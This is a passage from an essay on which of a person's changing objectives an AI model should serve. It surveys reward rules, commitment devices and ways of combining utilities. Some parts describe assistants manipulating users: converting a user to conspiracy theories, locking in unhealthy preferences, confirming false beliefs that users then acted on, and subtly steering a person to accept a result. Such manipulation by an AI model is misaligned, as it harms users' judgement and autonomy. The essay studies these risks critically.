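But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant arrives, it will work to keep him one. If he drifts back to his old views by chance, the assistant converts him back to conspiracy theories, over his objections. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. In their gentler example, a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot goes on encouraging those patterns, although Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again every month may not help, because by then he may prefer to stay as he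 is.

An assistant that serves a person's initial objective may even have a reason to change that objective. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing poetry, but an assistant could push him to, and once he lives as a poet, he hates it. An assistant serving his initial objective should push him into poetry and keep him there, although he then scores his life at −10 at every step.

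Scoring everything by the *final* objective is appealing because people often judge better in hindsight. But it also gives the assistant the most freedom to manipulate, because the assistant can change the objective that it will be scored by. Converting Bob raises its score even if there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues argue that training language models on human ratings can resemble this rule, since people rate an answer after reading it. A model can raise its score by improving the answer or by persuading the reader that the answer is good.

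The remaining option is to serve a *privileged* objective, chosen because it is the right one for the person, regardless of when she has it or whether she ever does. We can't tell from the tables which objective that is. Choosing the right one also doesn't prevent every bad outcome. If Derek's ambition is the privileged objective, the assistant still turns him into a man who doesn't have that ambition.

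### Limiting the assistant's influence

The other three of the paper's eight rules are meant to avoid choosing between objectives by comparing the person with how she would have been without the assistant.

Under *natural shifts reward*, the assistant scores each moment by the objectives the person would probably have had at that moment if the assistant had done nothing. Her objectives can still change as she grows up, changes her mind or gives up meat, but the assistant can't raise its score by making her easier to please. This rule also fails for Derek. Left alone, he would keep his ambition, so at every moment the rule rewards the assistant for pushing him into the life he will hate.

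A stricter rule, *constrained real-time reward*, has the assistant serve whichever objective she has at each moment, but allows only policies under which her objectives develop exactly as they would without the assistant. This protects Bob and Derek, but rules out a tutor who makes a child curious about chemistry. In most of the paper's examples, the rule allows the assistant only to do nothing.

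Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, *ParetoUD*, lets an assistant influence a person's objectives only if its policy is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person could come to have. From the policies that meet this condition, the assistant picks one that it can't improve according to one reward function without making it worse according to another. Suppose, for example, that Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor's present self and the two possible future selves disagree about which career is better, but all three think that staying undecided is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career.

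Such agreement is probably rare. The rule gives a veto to every version of Taylor that the assistant could bring about, however strange, so a more powerful assistant is allowed to do less. The rule also needs a definition of doing nothing. For a news feed, this could mean posts in chronological order, posts picked at random or no feed at all. If Ruth has a standing order for salad, either delivering it or cancelling it could count as doing nothing.

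The next table shows what the assistant does under each rule when Bob starts as his original self, Derek starts with his ambition and a news reader starts out trusting the service. The second column also describes Diana, a woman on a sofa whose assistant can nudge her to exercise.

| Rule | Bob and Diana | Derek | News reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Leaves them alone | Pushes him to write | Clickbait |
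| Real-time | Changes them | Leaves him alone | News until the last item |
| Initial | Leaves them alone | Pushes him to write | Clickbait |
| Final | Changes them | Pushes him to write | News |
| Privileged | Depends on the objective | Depends on the objective | Depends on the objective |
| Natural shifts | Leaves them alone | Pushes him to write | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leaves them alone | Leaves him alone | News |
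| ParetoUD | Leaves them alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her phone. In this state, she scores a nudge from her assistant at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised and feels more energetic, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the assistant to nudge her even when she is tired and would rather be left alone.

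The model gives Diana the same numbers and structure as Bob, so any rule that uses only this information treats them alike. Many people would want the assistant to leave Bob alone and get Diana off the sofa. If they are right, no such rule can be correct in both cases.

An obvious reply is that the model leaves out why each person's views changed. Bob's changed because the assistant fed him falsehoods, and Diana's changed because she went for a run. This is a good reply and suggests where to look for a better rule. Carroll and colleagues accept that the omission is part of the problem, but doubt that anyone could get every relevant fact out of people and into a reward function. They also note that their reward functions can't directly score a change from one reward function to another, so the model can't represent that Diana minds being talked into exercise but wouldn't mind coming to enjoy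 it.

### Trusting the calm self

If the numbers don't determine which objective to serve, the designer needs another reason to choose one. A common suggestion is to trust people when they are calm. In the 1950s, the philosopher Richard Brandt described an ideal observer who is fully informed, impartial and "in a calm frame of mind". A person who craves chips after smelling them doesn't meet this standard, because she is not thinking about her afternoon. Bernheim and Rangel describe a drug user's hot mode as a malfunction, which fits the suggestion.

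Carroll and colleagues also lean against counting every passing state, such as being full after breakfast, as a change of objective. But they warn that reward-learning methods do not reliably separate hunger, mood and mistaken beliefs from preferences, so an assistant may have to treat them all alike.

Ruth is calm at half past nine, but unlike an ideal observer, she doesn't know everything. In the projection-bias example, she underestimated how much she would enjoy the fries, so her mistake was ordering the salad. A person in pain or in love may also know something that she can't fully recall a week later. An assistant that always follows the preferences Ruth has when she is calm will miss anything she can learn only when she is hungry.

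Calm people don't always have good judgement, either. Diana is probably calmer on the sofa than after a run. Someone angry at a cruel employer may be seeing her job accurately for the first time in years, and an assistant that waits for her to cool down before helping her resign could be serving the employer's interests.

### Taking the long-run view

Another suggestion is to serve the objective that counts all the consequences, including distant ones, which would treat present bias as an error to correct. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) similarly argues that chat assistants that advise people on their lives shouldn't mainly aim to please them in the next turn, and proposes making long-run well-being a training target. It concedes that heavy-handed guidance can provoke resistance, and that an assistant has to guide people without becoming paternalistic.

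An assistant that applies this view strictly may never recommend fries. Suppose that fries would give Ruth 3 units more pleasure today than salad, but that one salad makes each of the next 500 days better by 0.02 units, or 10 units in total. The assistant recommends salad today, and the same calculation leads it to recommend salad again tomorrow. This may be correct if the estimates are accurate. But a small error in the estimated daily benefit is multiplied by 500. If the true benefit were 0.005 units a day, the total would be only 2.5 units, and fries would be the better choice today.

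Parfit raised a deeper difficulty with counting a person's future desires. Suppose a young man wants to be a poet, and wants this whether or not he will still care about poetry when he is older. By middle age he doesn't care about it at all, and few people think he must now write poems to satisfy his younger self. But if a desire stops giving him a reason to act once he no longer has it, it is hard to explain why a desire he doesn't yet have should already give him one. Someone who asks Ruth to give up her lunch for the sake of her seventy-year-old self needs to explain why her wishes at seventy should count today when her wishes at ten don't.

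The difference may be that the seventy-year-old will enjoy and suffer things, while the ten-year-old no longer can. That is a good reason for the assistant to protect Ruth's future health, which she will need whatever she comes to want. It is a much weaker reason to serve her future tastes, which nobody knows and which the assistant may help to form.

### What the person endorses on reflection

Ruth could also settle the matter herself if she has a preference about her preferences. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from other animals in caring which of their desires they act on. He imagined two drug addicts with the same craving, an unwilling one who wants not to act on it and a willing one who is content with it. On this view, an assistant that withholds the drug serves the unwilling addict's preference about his own desires but overrules the willing addict.

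The test has a clear advantage over the previous two because it doesn't assume that calm or far-sighted desires always win. If Ruth thinks about her noon orders and decides she is happy to be someone who likes fries, the assistant should order them. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) build on the same idea. They describe preferences in four layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal identity to abstract values. In their view, an assistant's influence is acceptable only if, among other conditions, it keeps changes in these layers coherent, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection.

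Critics of Frankfurt ask why a desire about desires should have special authority when it is just another desire. Ruth may want not to want fries because her mother was ashamed of her weight. She would then need a third desire as a basis for approving the second, and so on. Carroll and colleagues describe an answer by the economist David George, who argued that usually only the first-order preference changes. As long as the second-order preference stays the same, a person can use it to judge the change. Hunger seems to work like this for many people, who want the fries but still wish they didn't.

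Bob's conversion is different. If conspiracy content changes what he believes, whom he trusts and what sort of person he hopes to be, he will endorse the result as fully as anyone could.

*Who's in Charge?* found something similar in real conversations with Claude. Some users adopted false beliefs that the assistant had confirmed, then acted on them by ending relationships, moving away or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of them continued to express the beliefs rather than regret. Users who had sent personal messages written by the assistant did sometimes regret it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The study could detect regret only if the user voiced it in the same conversation, so some of the believers may have changed their minds later. Still, a person's later approval is a poor test of influence that works by changing her judgement.

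Carroll and colleagues summarise two tests for nudges that differ on this point. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off afterwards by her own judgement. Richard Pettigrew replied that a manipulative nudge could pass this test, and asked for her agreement both before and after. Pettigrew's test protects original Bob, because he refuses, but it also prevents the assistant from nudging tired Diana off the sofa, because she refuses too.

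Asking people to reflect on what they want affects their answer. Kanwal and Tran point out that people often form a preference when asked for it, and that the wording of the question influences it. More people accept a medical treatment if they hear how many patients survive than if they hear how many die. An assistant that asks Ruth "Are you happy with how you've been eating?" may get a different considered view from one that asks "Did you enjoy your lunches?"

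### Holding the person to an advance commitment

Besides expressing a preference, Alice predicted what she would ask for and said in advance that her helper should refuse, as Ulysses did. Ulysses' crew had good reason to obey his earlier order, since he had described the state he would be in and told them to ignore what he said in it. Some psychiatric patients make similar arrangements, known as Ulysses contracts, in which they ask doctors to treat them during a future episode of illness even if they refuse at the time.

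An assistant could be better than most friends at holding a person to a plan. Carroll and colleagues note that it can credibly commit to carrying out the plan, provided the person can't switch it off. Existing tools that enforce a user's own limits on apps and websites show how hard that condition is to get right. *SwitchTube* (2026) calls finding the right level of strictness for such tools a universal challenge. If people can easily override a block, it may achieve nothing, but if they can't override it at all, they may get frustrated and abandon the tool.

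Current language models may not keep such promises reliably. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), models promised to do something for a member of a group chat. With no special instructions, three of them dropped the promise in 31% to 64% of runs where nobody had cancelled it, though some of these failures came from requests that left out text the model needed. Another model still acted in 69% of runs where the person it had made the promise to directly cancelled it. A model that forgets Alice's rule, or keeps enforcing it after she has properly withdrawn it, would fail her whichever objective it should serve.

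Even a reliable assistant needs a reason to prefer the earlier Alice. She knew less than the later Alice because she had not yet lived under the rule. Her health may have improved since. She may also have chosen the commitment badly, as many gym members did in Carrera and colleagues' study.

A well-known case from Parfit makes the earlier self very sympathetic. A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates and plans to give them to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to revoke it, and in middle age he does ask.

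His wife may feel she owes her promise to the young man, and that the older one can't release her from it. But the older man thinks he was naive then, not that he is ill or tempted now. If we side with the young man because we admire his generosity, we are judging the two objectives by our own values rather than by which of them she made the promise to. If the young man had been a miser who bound himself never to give anything away, few people would want his wife to hold him to it.

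### Moods that pass and changes that last

Ulysses and the nobleman differ in whether the earlier self comes back. Once the ship has passed the Sirens, Ulysses has the same objective as when he gave the order, and he can say whether he is glad the crew obeyed. The nobleman never returns to the objective he had as a young man, so his younger self can't say whether he is glad his wife kept her word. A person who switches back and forth between objectives can therefore check her commitments in a way that someone whose objective has changed for good can't.

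The same rule for choosing which objective to serve can work in one case and fail in another. Suppose Ruth eats fries every noon because she is hungry and regrets them every evening. An advance commitment suits her, because each evening she can renew, relax or drop it. Serving her initial objective makes little sense, because which objective counts as initial depends on whether she installed the assistant before or after breakfast. Serving her final objective is just as arbitrary, because that depends on what time of day the record ends.

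In the case where Ruth gave up meat for good in March, following her active objective works well. An assistant following her initial objective would still be giving her chicken in June. A January promise never to let her skip meat would hold her to a view she no longer has. Her final objective suits her after March, but an assistant that foresaw the change and followed that objective would already be withholding meat in February, when she still wanted it.

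When the assistant first receives an unusual request, it can't tell which kind of change caused it. Alice may order fast food because she has had a bad evening, or because she has thought it over and decided that she has worried enough about her health. The assistant can learn more by asking her again when she is rested and has eaten. If she asks for fast food only late at night, her original rule probably still represents what she wants the rest of the time. If she also asks for it on Sunday after a good breakfast, and says that she remembers the rule and no longer agrees with it, the case for enforcing the rule is weak.

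Waiting to see whether a change in preference lasts does little harm when Alice is choosing dinner, but it does more when she wants to leave her job or refuse an operation. An AI also shouldn't always favour a lasting change, because some changes are arbitrary, as Keswani and colleagues warned. An addiction can last for decades, and a doubt about a marriage can be right even if it lasts only an evening.

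The assistant can also turn one kind of change into the other. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference had been weak at first. If the assistant refuses Alice burgers for a year, she may stop wanting them. The assistant that soothed her worries would also leave her content, but the Alice who gave the first instruction would approve only of the one that refused her requests. The refusing assistant still wouldn't satisfy ParetoUD if, on the evenings in between, a hungry Alice would rather have had no assistant.

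## Combining the objectives, or leaving the decision to the person

An assistant could choose a lunch that scores reasonably well on both of Ruth's objectives. Suppose her planning function gives salad 10, soup 6 and fries 0, and her hungry function gives salad 0, soup 6 and fries 10. The assistant knows both functions exactly and has to order one dish for Tuesday. Carroll and colleagues' eight rules mostly concern which scores count. The assistant also has to combine the scores, and several reasonable methods lead to different lunches.

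| How the assistant combines the functions | Salad | Soup | Fries | It orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds them | 10 | 12 | 10 | Soup |
| Triples the hungry function, then adds | 10 | 24 | 30 | Fries |
| Weights planning 0.8 and hunger 0.2, then adds | 8 | 6 | 2 | Salad |
| Multiplies them | 0 | 36 | 0 | Soup |
| Triples the hungry function, then multiplies | 0 | 108 | 0 | Soup |

### The missing common unit

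Tripling the hungry function leaves Ruth's ranking unchanged, yet the sum now picks fries instead of soup.

We can make the numbers more meaningful by asking her about gambles. If soup is worth 6 to her while she is planning, she should be indifferent between soup for certain and a 60% chance of salad with a 40% chance of fries. Her answers, whether she is planning or hungry, show where soup lies between fries and salad, but they don't fix the unit or zero point of the scale, much as a temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. We can't use her choices to compare a unit of one function with a unit of the other, because only one function is active at a time. The assistant could ask her which is worse, getting salad when she wants fries or fries when she wants salad, but she would have to answer while either planning or hungry.

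A designer could rescale both functions to run from 0 to 10, as they do here. Tripling either function would then no longer affect the sum, but the result would depend on what else is on the menu. Suppose the canteen adds a stale sandwich worth 0 to planning Ruth and −10 to hungry Ruth. The hungry function now covers 20 points, and rescaling it to run from 0 to 10 gives salad 5, soup 8 and fries 10. Salad's total is 15 and soup's is 14, so adding a sandwich the assistant wouldn't choose makes it switch from soup to salad. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the same condition whose failure made one utility function look inadequate.

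The mathematician John Nash's rule for bargaining avoids the problem of units. It measures each side's gain over a fallback, the outcome if the two sides fail to agree, and picks the option for which the product of the gains is largest. Tripling one function triples every product, so the same option wins. If the fallback scores zero on both functions, the assistant orders soup however the functions are scaled.

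The rule depends heavily on the fallback, though. If failing to agree means going without lunch, and this is worth −1 to planning Ruth and −20 to hungry Ruth, the products are 11 × 20 = 220 for salad, 7 × 26 = 182 for soup and 1 × 30 = 30 for fries. The assistant orders salad, because hungry Ruth has more to lose from having no lunch. That makes sense between two people, since the one who would lose less without a deal usually gets the better deal. But Ruth's two selves never bargain, so they have no real fallback and the designer has to make one up.

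### What the weights stand for

Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 might represent the share of time each function is active. In the example, the assistant orders salad if the planning function's weight is above 0.6, fries if it is below 0.4 and soup in between. But weights alone don't put the two functions on a common scale. If we keep 0.8 and 0.2 but triple the hungry function's values, the totals become 8 for salad, 8.4 for soup and 6 for fries, so the assistant orders soup instead of salad.

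Time is also a questionable measure of importance. Ruth is hungry for only a small part of the day, but that is when she eats. An assistant could change the weights by giving her a biscuit at eleven, because the hungry function would then be active for less of the day.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives a moral argument for weighting. He proposes that a person use her current beliefs about what will happen, together with a weighted average of the utility functions of her past, present and future selves. He rejects the ideas that her utility function never really changes, that a higher-order function can settle the matter, and that one of her functions is the true one. A short essay with the same title explains that every self gets some weight because future selves have to live with the decision and past selves may have made sacrifices that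 put her where she is now.

If Ruth's two functions keep alternating, her past and future selves have the same two functions as her present ones, so giving every moment equal weight produces 0.8 and 0.2 again. The proposal makes more difference when a change lasts. If Ruth gives up meat, her past meat-eating selves still count when choosing her dinner. Giving them a small weight might be reasonable if they had sacrificed something for her present life, but they don't seem to have done so by eating meat.

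The average can also depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose an earlier Ruth valued fries at 1 if they led to a sluggish afternoon and at 5 if they didn't, and was certain that they would. Today's Ruth thinks a sluggish afternoon is only 50% likely. If the outcome is simply "fries", the earlier self contributes a value of 1, because she was certain of the sluggish afternoon. If we list the two afternoons separately and apply today's beliefs, she contributes 3. Pettigrew proposes using descriptions detailed enough to include everything that any of the selves cares about. This removes the inconsistency, but an assistant that knows Ruth mainly through her lunch orders would find it hard to produce such descriptions.

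Weights can also represent uncertainty. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, describes a proposed learner that assigns each candidate utility function a probability of being the correct one and acts on the weighted average until it knows more. The arithmetic is the same as for a compromise, but further evidence should push one of the probabilities towards 1, whereas a compromise between two real objectives should remain a compromise. The learner also needs a standard for what makes a function correct, and if Ruth really has two objectives, there may be no answer to which one is correct.

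### Building one objective out of conflicting ones

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that objectives can't be inferred from behaviour alone, has explored other ways of combining them. *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* compares three ways to resolve the inconsistency of a person who discounts short-term rewards much faster than long-term ones. Suppose the weight on long-term rewards shrinks by 1% each turn and the weight on short-term rewards shrinks by half. Ten turns ahead, a long-term reward still counts for about 90% of its value, and a short-term reward for about 0.1%.

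This is why keeping today's weights permanently almost eliminates pleasure. One commenter defended keeping them as correct by definition, because an agent designing its successor would give it the agent's current objective. But this argument favours whichever objective the agent has when it designs the successor.

Another fix is to discount both rewards at the slow rate. This makes the person's choices consistent, but a pleasure ten turns away now counts about 900 times as much as before. Someone who used to eat cake when she came across it would start planning well ahead to get it.

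In the third repair, the assistant designs a new objective based on how the person lives. If Ruth has fries one day in five and regards this as a quirk, the assistant keeps that proportion but picks the days when a sluggish afternoon matters least. If she sees fries as an indulgence, it aims for slightly fewer, and if she sees them as a sin, it aims for none. This is the most humane of the three repairs, but it takes her present habits as the starting point and relies on her description of them, which may depend on whether she is hungry.

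Armstrong's larger proposal starts with what he calls partial preferences. These are comparisons people make in their heads along one dimension while holding everything else fixed, such as wishing to be rich rather than poor. The proposal has roughly these steps:

1. Find the person's partial preferences and how strongly she holds each one, using brief hypothetical questions that are unlikely to change her mind.
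2. Group similar preferences and extend each group to situations she hasn't considered.
3. Put the groups on a common scale and add them up.
4. Raise or lower the weights according to her preferences about her own preferences.

In the lunch example, suppose Ruth wishes that hunger had less influence on her. Her wish doesn't specify how much the assistant should reduce the hungry function's weight, and the amount affects which lunch it orders. If it halves the weight, the totals become 10 for salad, 9 for soup and 5 for fries, so it orders salad. If it reduces the weight by only a tenth, it orders soup.

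Armstrong hopes that such details won't matter much, because a compromise usually exists and strong general preferences will rule out disasters. For example, a preference against killing everyone should prevail under almost any weighting. This is plausible for disasters, but it doesn't help with choosing between soup and salad. It is also hard to extend preferences to unfamiliar situations. Someone who values happy conscious experience may have no idea which machines could have it, and she can't find out by extrapolating from her other opinions.

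Armstrong also foresees that people may reject the result. If an AI tells Ruth what she really prefers, she may well say no just because a machine told her. Involving her in constructing the result might help, but he considers letting the AI subtly steer her towards accepting it, which would undermine the reason for consulting her.

### Keeping only the rankings that no choice contradicts

Some economists avoid the problem of units by using only choices. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Ruth chooses salad over soup when she orders ahead and soup over salad at noon, so the rule leaves that pair unranked, along with the other two pairs. An assistant following this rule could exclude only the stale sandwich.

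To apply the rule, the assistant first has to decide what counts as the same lunch. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would stay the same if somebody else made the decision. Ruth's hunger while she eats belongs in the description of the lunch, because it would still be there if the assistant ordered for her. The time at which she places the order doesn't belong, because she would no longer be placing one. The assistant therefore can't remove her reversal by treating "fries that Ruth chose at noon" as a separate dish, since it can't deliver a lunch that Ruth chose herself.

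The rule never ranks an option the person chose from a menu below another option on that menu, and it ranks as many pairs as any rule with this property can. Its rankings also never form a cycle, provided that the record covers every menu. Suppose Ruth chooses salad over soup, soup over fries and fries over salad when offered two at a time, but salad when offered all three. She has chosen both salad and fries when the other was available, so the rule leaves that pair unranked, which removes the cycle.

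Bernheim and Rangel prove that if each circumstance can occur with any menu, and Ruth maximises one utility function in each circumstance, then the rule ranks one dish above another exactly when all her functions do. The rule can therefore be applied without a theory of several selves.

The drawback of Bernheim and Rangel's rule is that it leaves many choices undecided. For example, a person with present bias might have a β of 0.95 and otherwise not discount. She can have 1 today or X in thirty days, and may face the decision all at once or in daily steps. Under the rule, the later reward is clearly better only if 0.95³⁰ × X is more than 1, so X must be above about 4.7. The immediate reward is clearly better only if X is below about 1.05. Between these values the rule gives no ranking, even though she would choose to wait for only slightly more than 1 if she could commit herself today. Bernheim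 and Rangel accept that their rule may be of little use for long-term decisions such as saving for retirement.

The rule also gives no way to judge a change in only the circumstances of a choice, which is a serious gap for a system that decides when to ask. For example, if an assistant moves its question from half past nine to noon and Ruth's lunch changes from salad to fries, the rule doesn't determine whether the move benefited or harmed her.

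A designer can rank more options by excluding some choices as unreliable. Excluding the noon orders puts salad first, while excluding the advance orders puts fries first. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a designer can't tell from the choices alone which to exclude, and they want anyone who excludes some to state that judgement openly and justify it.

### Finding the closest single ordering

The swaps index always produces an ordering. In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) count, for each choice, how many options on the menu an ordering ranks above the one the person took. They then pick the ordering with the smallest average count. Taking the worst of ten dishes counts as nine swaps and taking the second-best as one, whereas the Houtman–Maks index treats both as a single inconsistent choice.

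Suppose Ruth chooses 100 times from each menu, 80 times with the planning function active and 20 times with the hungry one.

| Ordering | Swaps, full menu only | Swaps, full menu and all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Salad, soup, fries | 40 | 100 |
| Salad, fries, soup | 20 | 140 |
| Fries, soup, salad | 160 | 400 |

The best ordering based only on her choices from the full menu puts soup last, because she never takes it when both her favourites are available. Adding her choices from pairs moves soup to the middle. If the two functions were active equally often, two orderings would tie for best even with the pairs included, one with salad first and one with fries first, and both would put soup last. Maximising the sum or the Nash product of the two functions would lead to soup. The swaps index treats choices made under the less frequent objective as errors, rather than finding a compromise between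 the two objectives.

That is the right treatment if they are errors. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the index recovers a person's true ordering whenever she chooses the better option in each pair more often than the worse one, across the menus that contain both. Many models of random mistakes satisfy this condition, but it can fail when people overlook good options. Lu and Netzer extend the index to shopping and find that some models of consumer choice violate the corresponding condition.

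The index can also mislead about how rational someone is. In the dual-system model, where Ruth chooses automatically unless she deliberates, Masatlioglu and Vu show that she may score as less rational when she deliberates more often. With the earlier numbers, if Ruth hardly ever deliberates, she takes salad over fries 25% of the time. If she deliberates on 20% of occasions, she takes it 40% of the time. The closest ordering puts fries first in both cases, so her extra deliberate choices count as mistakes.

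The swaps index and Bernheim and Rangel's rule can rank the same two options in opposite orders. Suppose someone chooses salad over soup 49 times and soup over fries 49 times. She also chooses soup once when all three are available, and fries over salad once. The swaps index ranks salad first and fries last, with two swaps in 100 choices. But she has never chosen salad when fries were available, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks fries above salad. The swaps ordering looks more sensible here, because it also uses the 98 choices in which salad and fries weren't both available. But if she thought carefully only about the other two choices, letting the 98 override them would be a mistake.

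### Whether there is a rational agent inside

The swaps index is easiest to defend if Ruth has a true ordering that her mistakes obscure. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden challenged this assumption in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argued that behavioural economists often picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and try to work out what the inner agent would choose. But psychology gives us no reason to expect that removing the faults would leave complete and consistent preferences. For example, if Ruth fancies whichever dish is nearest the till, perfect information and unlimited powers of reasoning might not change that, because her preference doesn't come from a mistake in reasoning.

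Bernheim can reply that the approach he developed with Rangel defines welfare in terms of choices and doesn't need an inner agent. This reply works as long as every choice counts. But a designer who excludes the noon orders because hunger distorts them needs some idea of what the person's undistorted preferences are.

Correcting a mistake also doesn't require assuming a complete ordering. If Ruth orders soup because she wrongly believes it is vegetarian, telling her the truth helps her whether or not she has settled views about fries. Most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants who saw that they had answered the same question differently changed their answers to match. This shows that people often want to be consistent, but they may have formed the consistent preference only when they saw the conflict.

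Armstrong accepts much of the criticism. He describes a person's utility function as constructed rather than discovered, so he doesn't need an inner agent either. But then there is no true answer to check the construction against, so two careful teams could build different objectives for Ruth without either team having misread her.

### Following the standards of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role instead of aiming to satisfy preferences. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. A narrow tool would have standards for its particular task, while those for a general assistant would describe what a good assistant does.

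Part of their argument is that some values may have no common measure even within one person. Ruth may be unable to rank a career in music against one in medicine, yet not be indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary in medicine should decide it, but it may not. We can represent this by giving each option a range of values, but not by giving it a single number. If music is worth somewhere between 4 and 8 and medicine somewhere between 5 and 7, neither is clearly better, and a small raise doesn't change that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think learning a reward function is suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

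In the canteen, the assistant's role might require it to follow Ruth's latest clear instruction, but to remind her once if that conflicts with an earlier one. At noon the assistant mentions the salad, and if she still wants fries, it orders them. It doesn't need to add up her two utility functions. An assistant in the role of a dietitian might follow a different rule, and Ruth could choose which assistant to use.

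One objection is that whoever writes the standard must then choose between Ruth's objectives. "Follow the latest instruction" favours hungry Ruth, and "keep to the plan" favours planning Ruth. Those negotiating the standard, including a canteen that makes more money on fries, will also bring their own preferences. A defender can answer that the rule is public and known in advance, so Ruth can object to it or go elsewhere, whereas she would probably never notice a weight of 0.8 inside a program. This is a good reason to prefer role-based standards for ordinary assistants. But it depends on Ruth having a real choice of assistants, and she may choose a strict one after breakfast and cancel it when she is hungry at noon.

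### Asking, waiting and acting only on agreement

An assistant could also leave the decision to Ruth. Suppose it aims to serve whichever function is active when she eats, and knows only that this is the planning function on 80% of days. If it always orders salad, it scores 10 on those days and 0 on the rest, averaging 8. If it asks, it scores 10 every time. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the question itself lowers her utility by less than 2 units. Even this simple calculation assumes that a unit means the same on both kinds of day.

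Asking becomes more burdensome as decisions multiply, and few people want an assistant that checks with them about every lunch. The assistant could ask less often by asking about the rule, for example whether it should accept changes after eleven. But her answer about the rule may depend on when it asks, just as her choice of lunch does.

The assistant could also keep Ruth's options open by reserving both dishes until noon, but this would waste a meal and let hungry Ruth decide. If Ruth would pay to have fries taken off the menu, keeping them available gives her the choice she was trying to avoid. Delay is easier to justify when one choice is hard to reverse. For example, if Ruth is considering resigning, the assistant could help her take a month's leave first, which gives both objectives a chance to be active before the decision is final.

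Finally, the assistant could act only where the objectives agree. This needs no common unit, but in the example the objectives agree only about the stale sandwich. Agreement becomes rarer with more functions. Two random orderings would agree about a given pair of dishes half the time, and all five of a set of five would agree one time in sixteen. An analyst who splits one objective into two could therefore make the assistant more passive. Like ParetoUD, this approach needs a definition of doing nothing.

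The assistant may find more agreement between the objectives by looking at several lunches together. Suppose Ruth alternates between salad and fries, and each function scores every lunch, including those she eats while the other is active. One function gives salad 10 and fries 0, and the other does the reverse. Her lunches then average 5 on both functions, while soup every day would score 6 on both, so the assistant could suggest soup without deciding which objective matters more. If she has salad four days in five, her lunches average 8 on one function and 2 on the other, and soup no longer scores higher on both.
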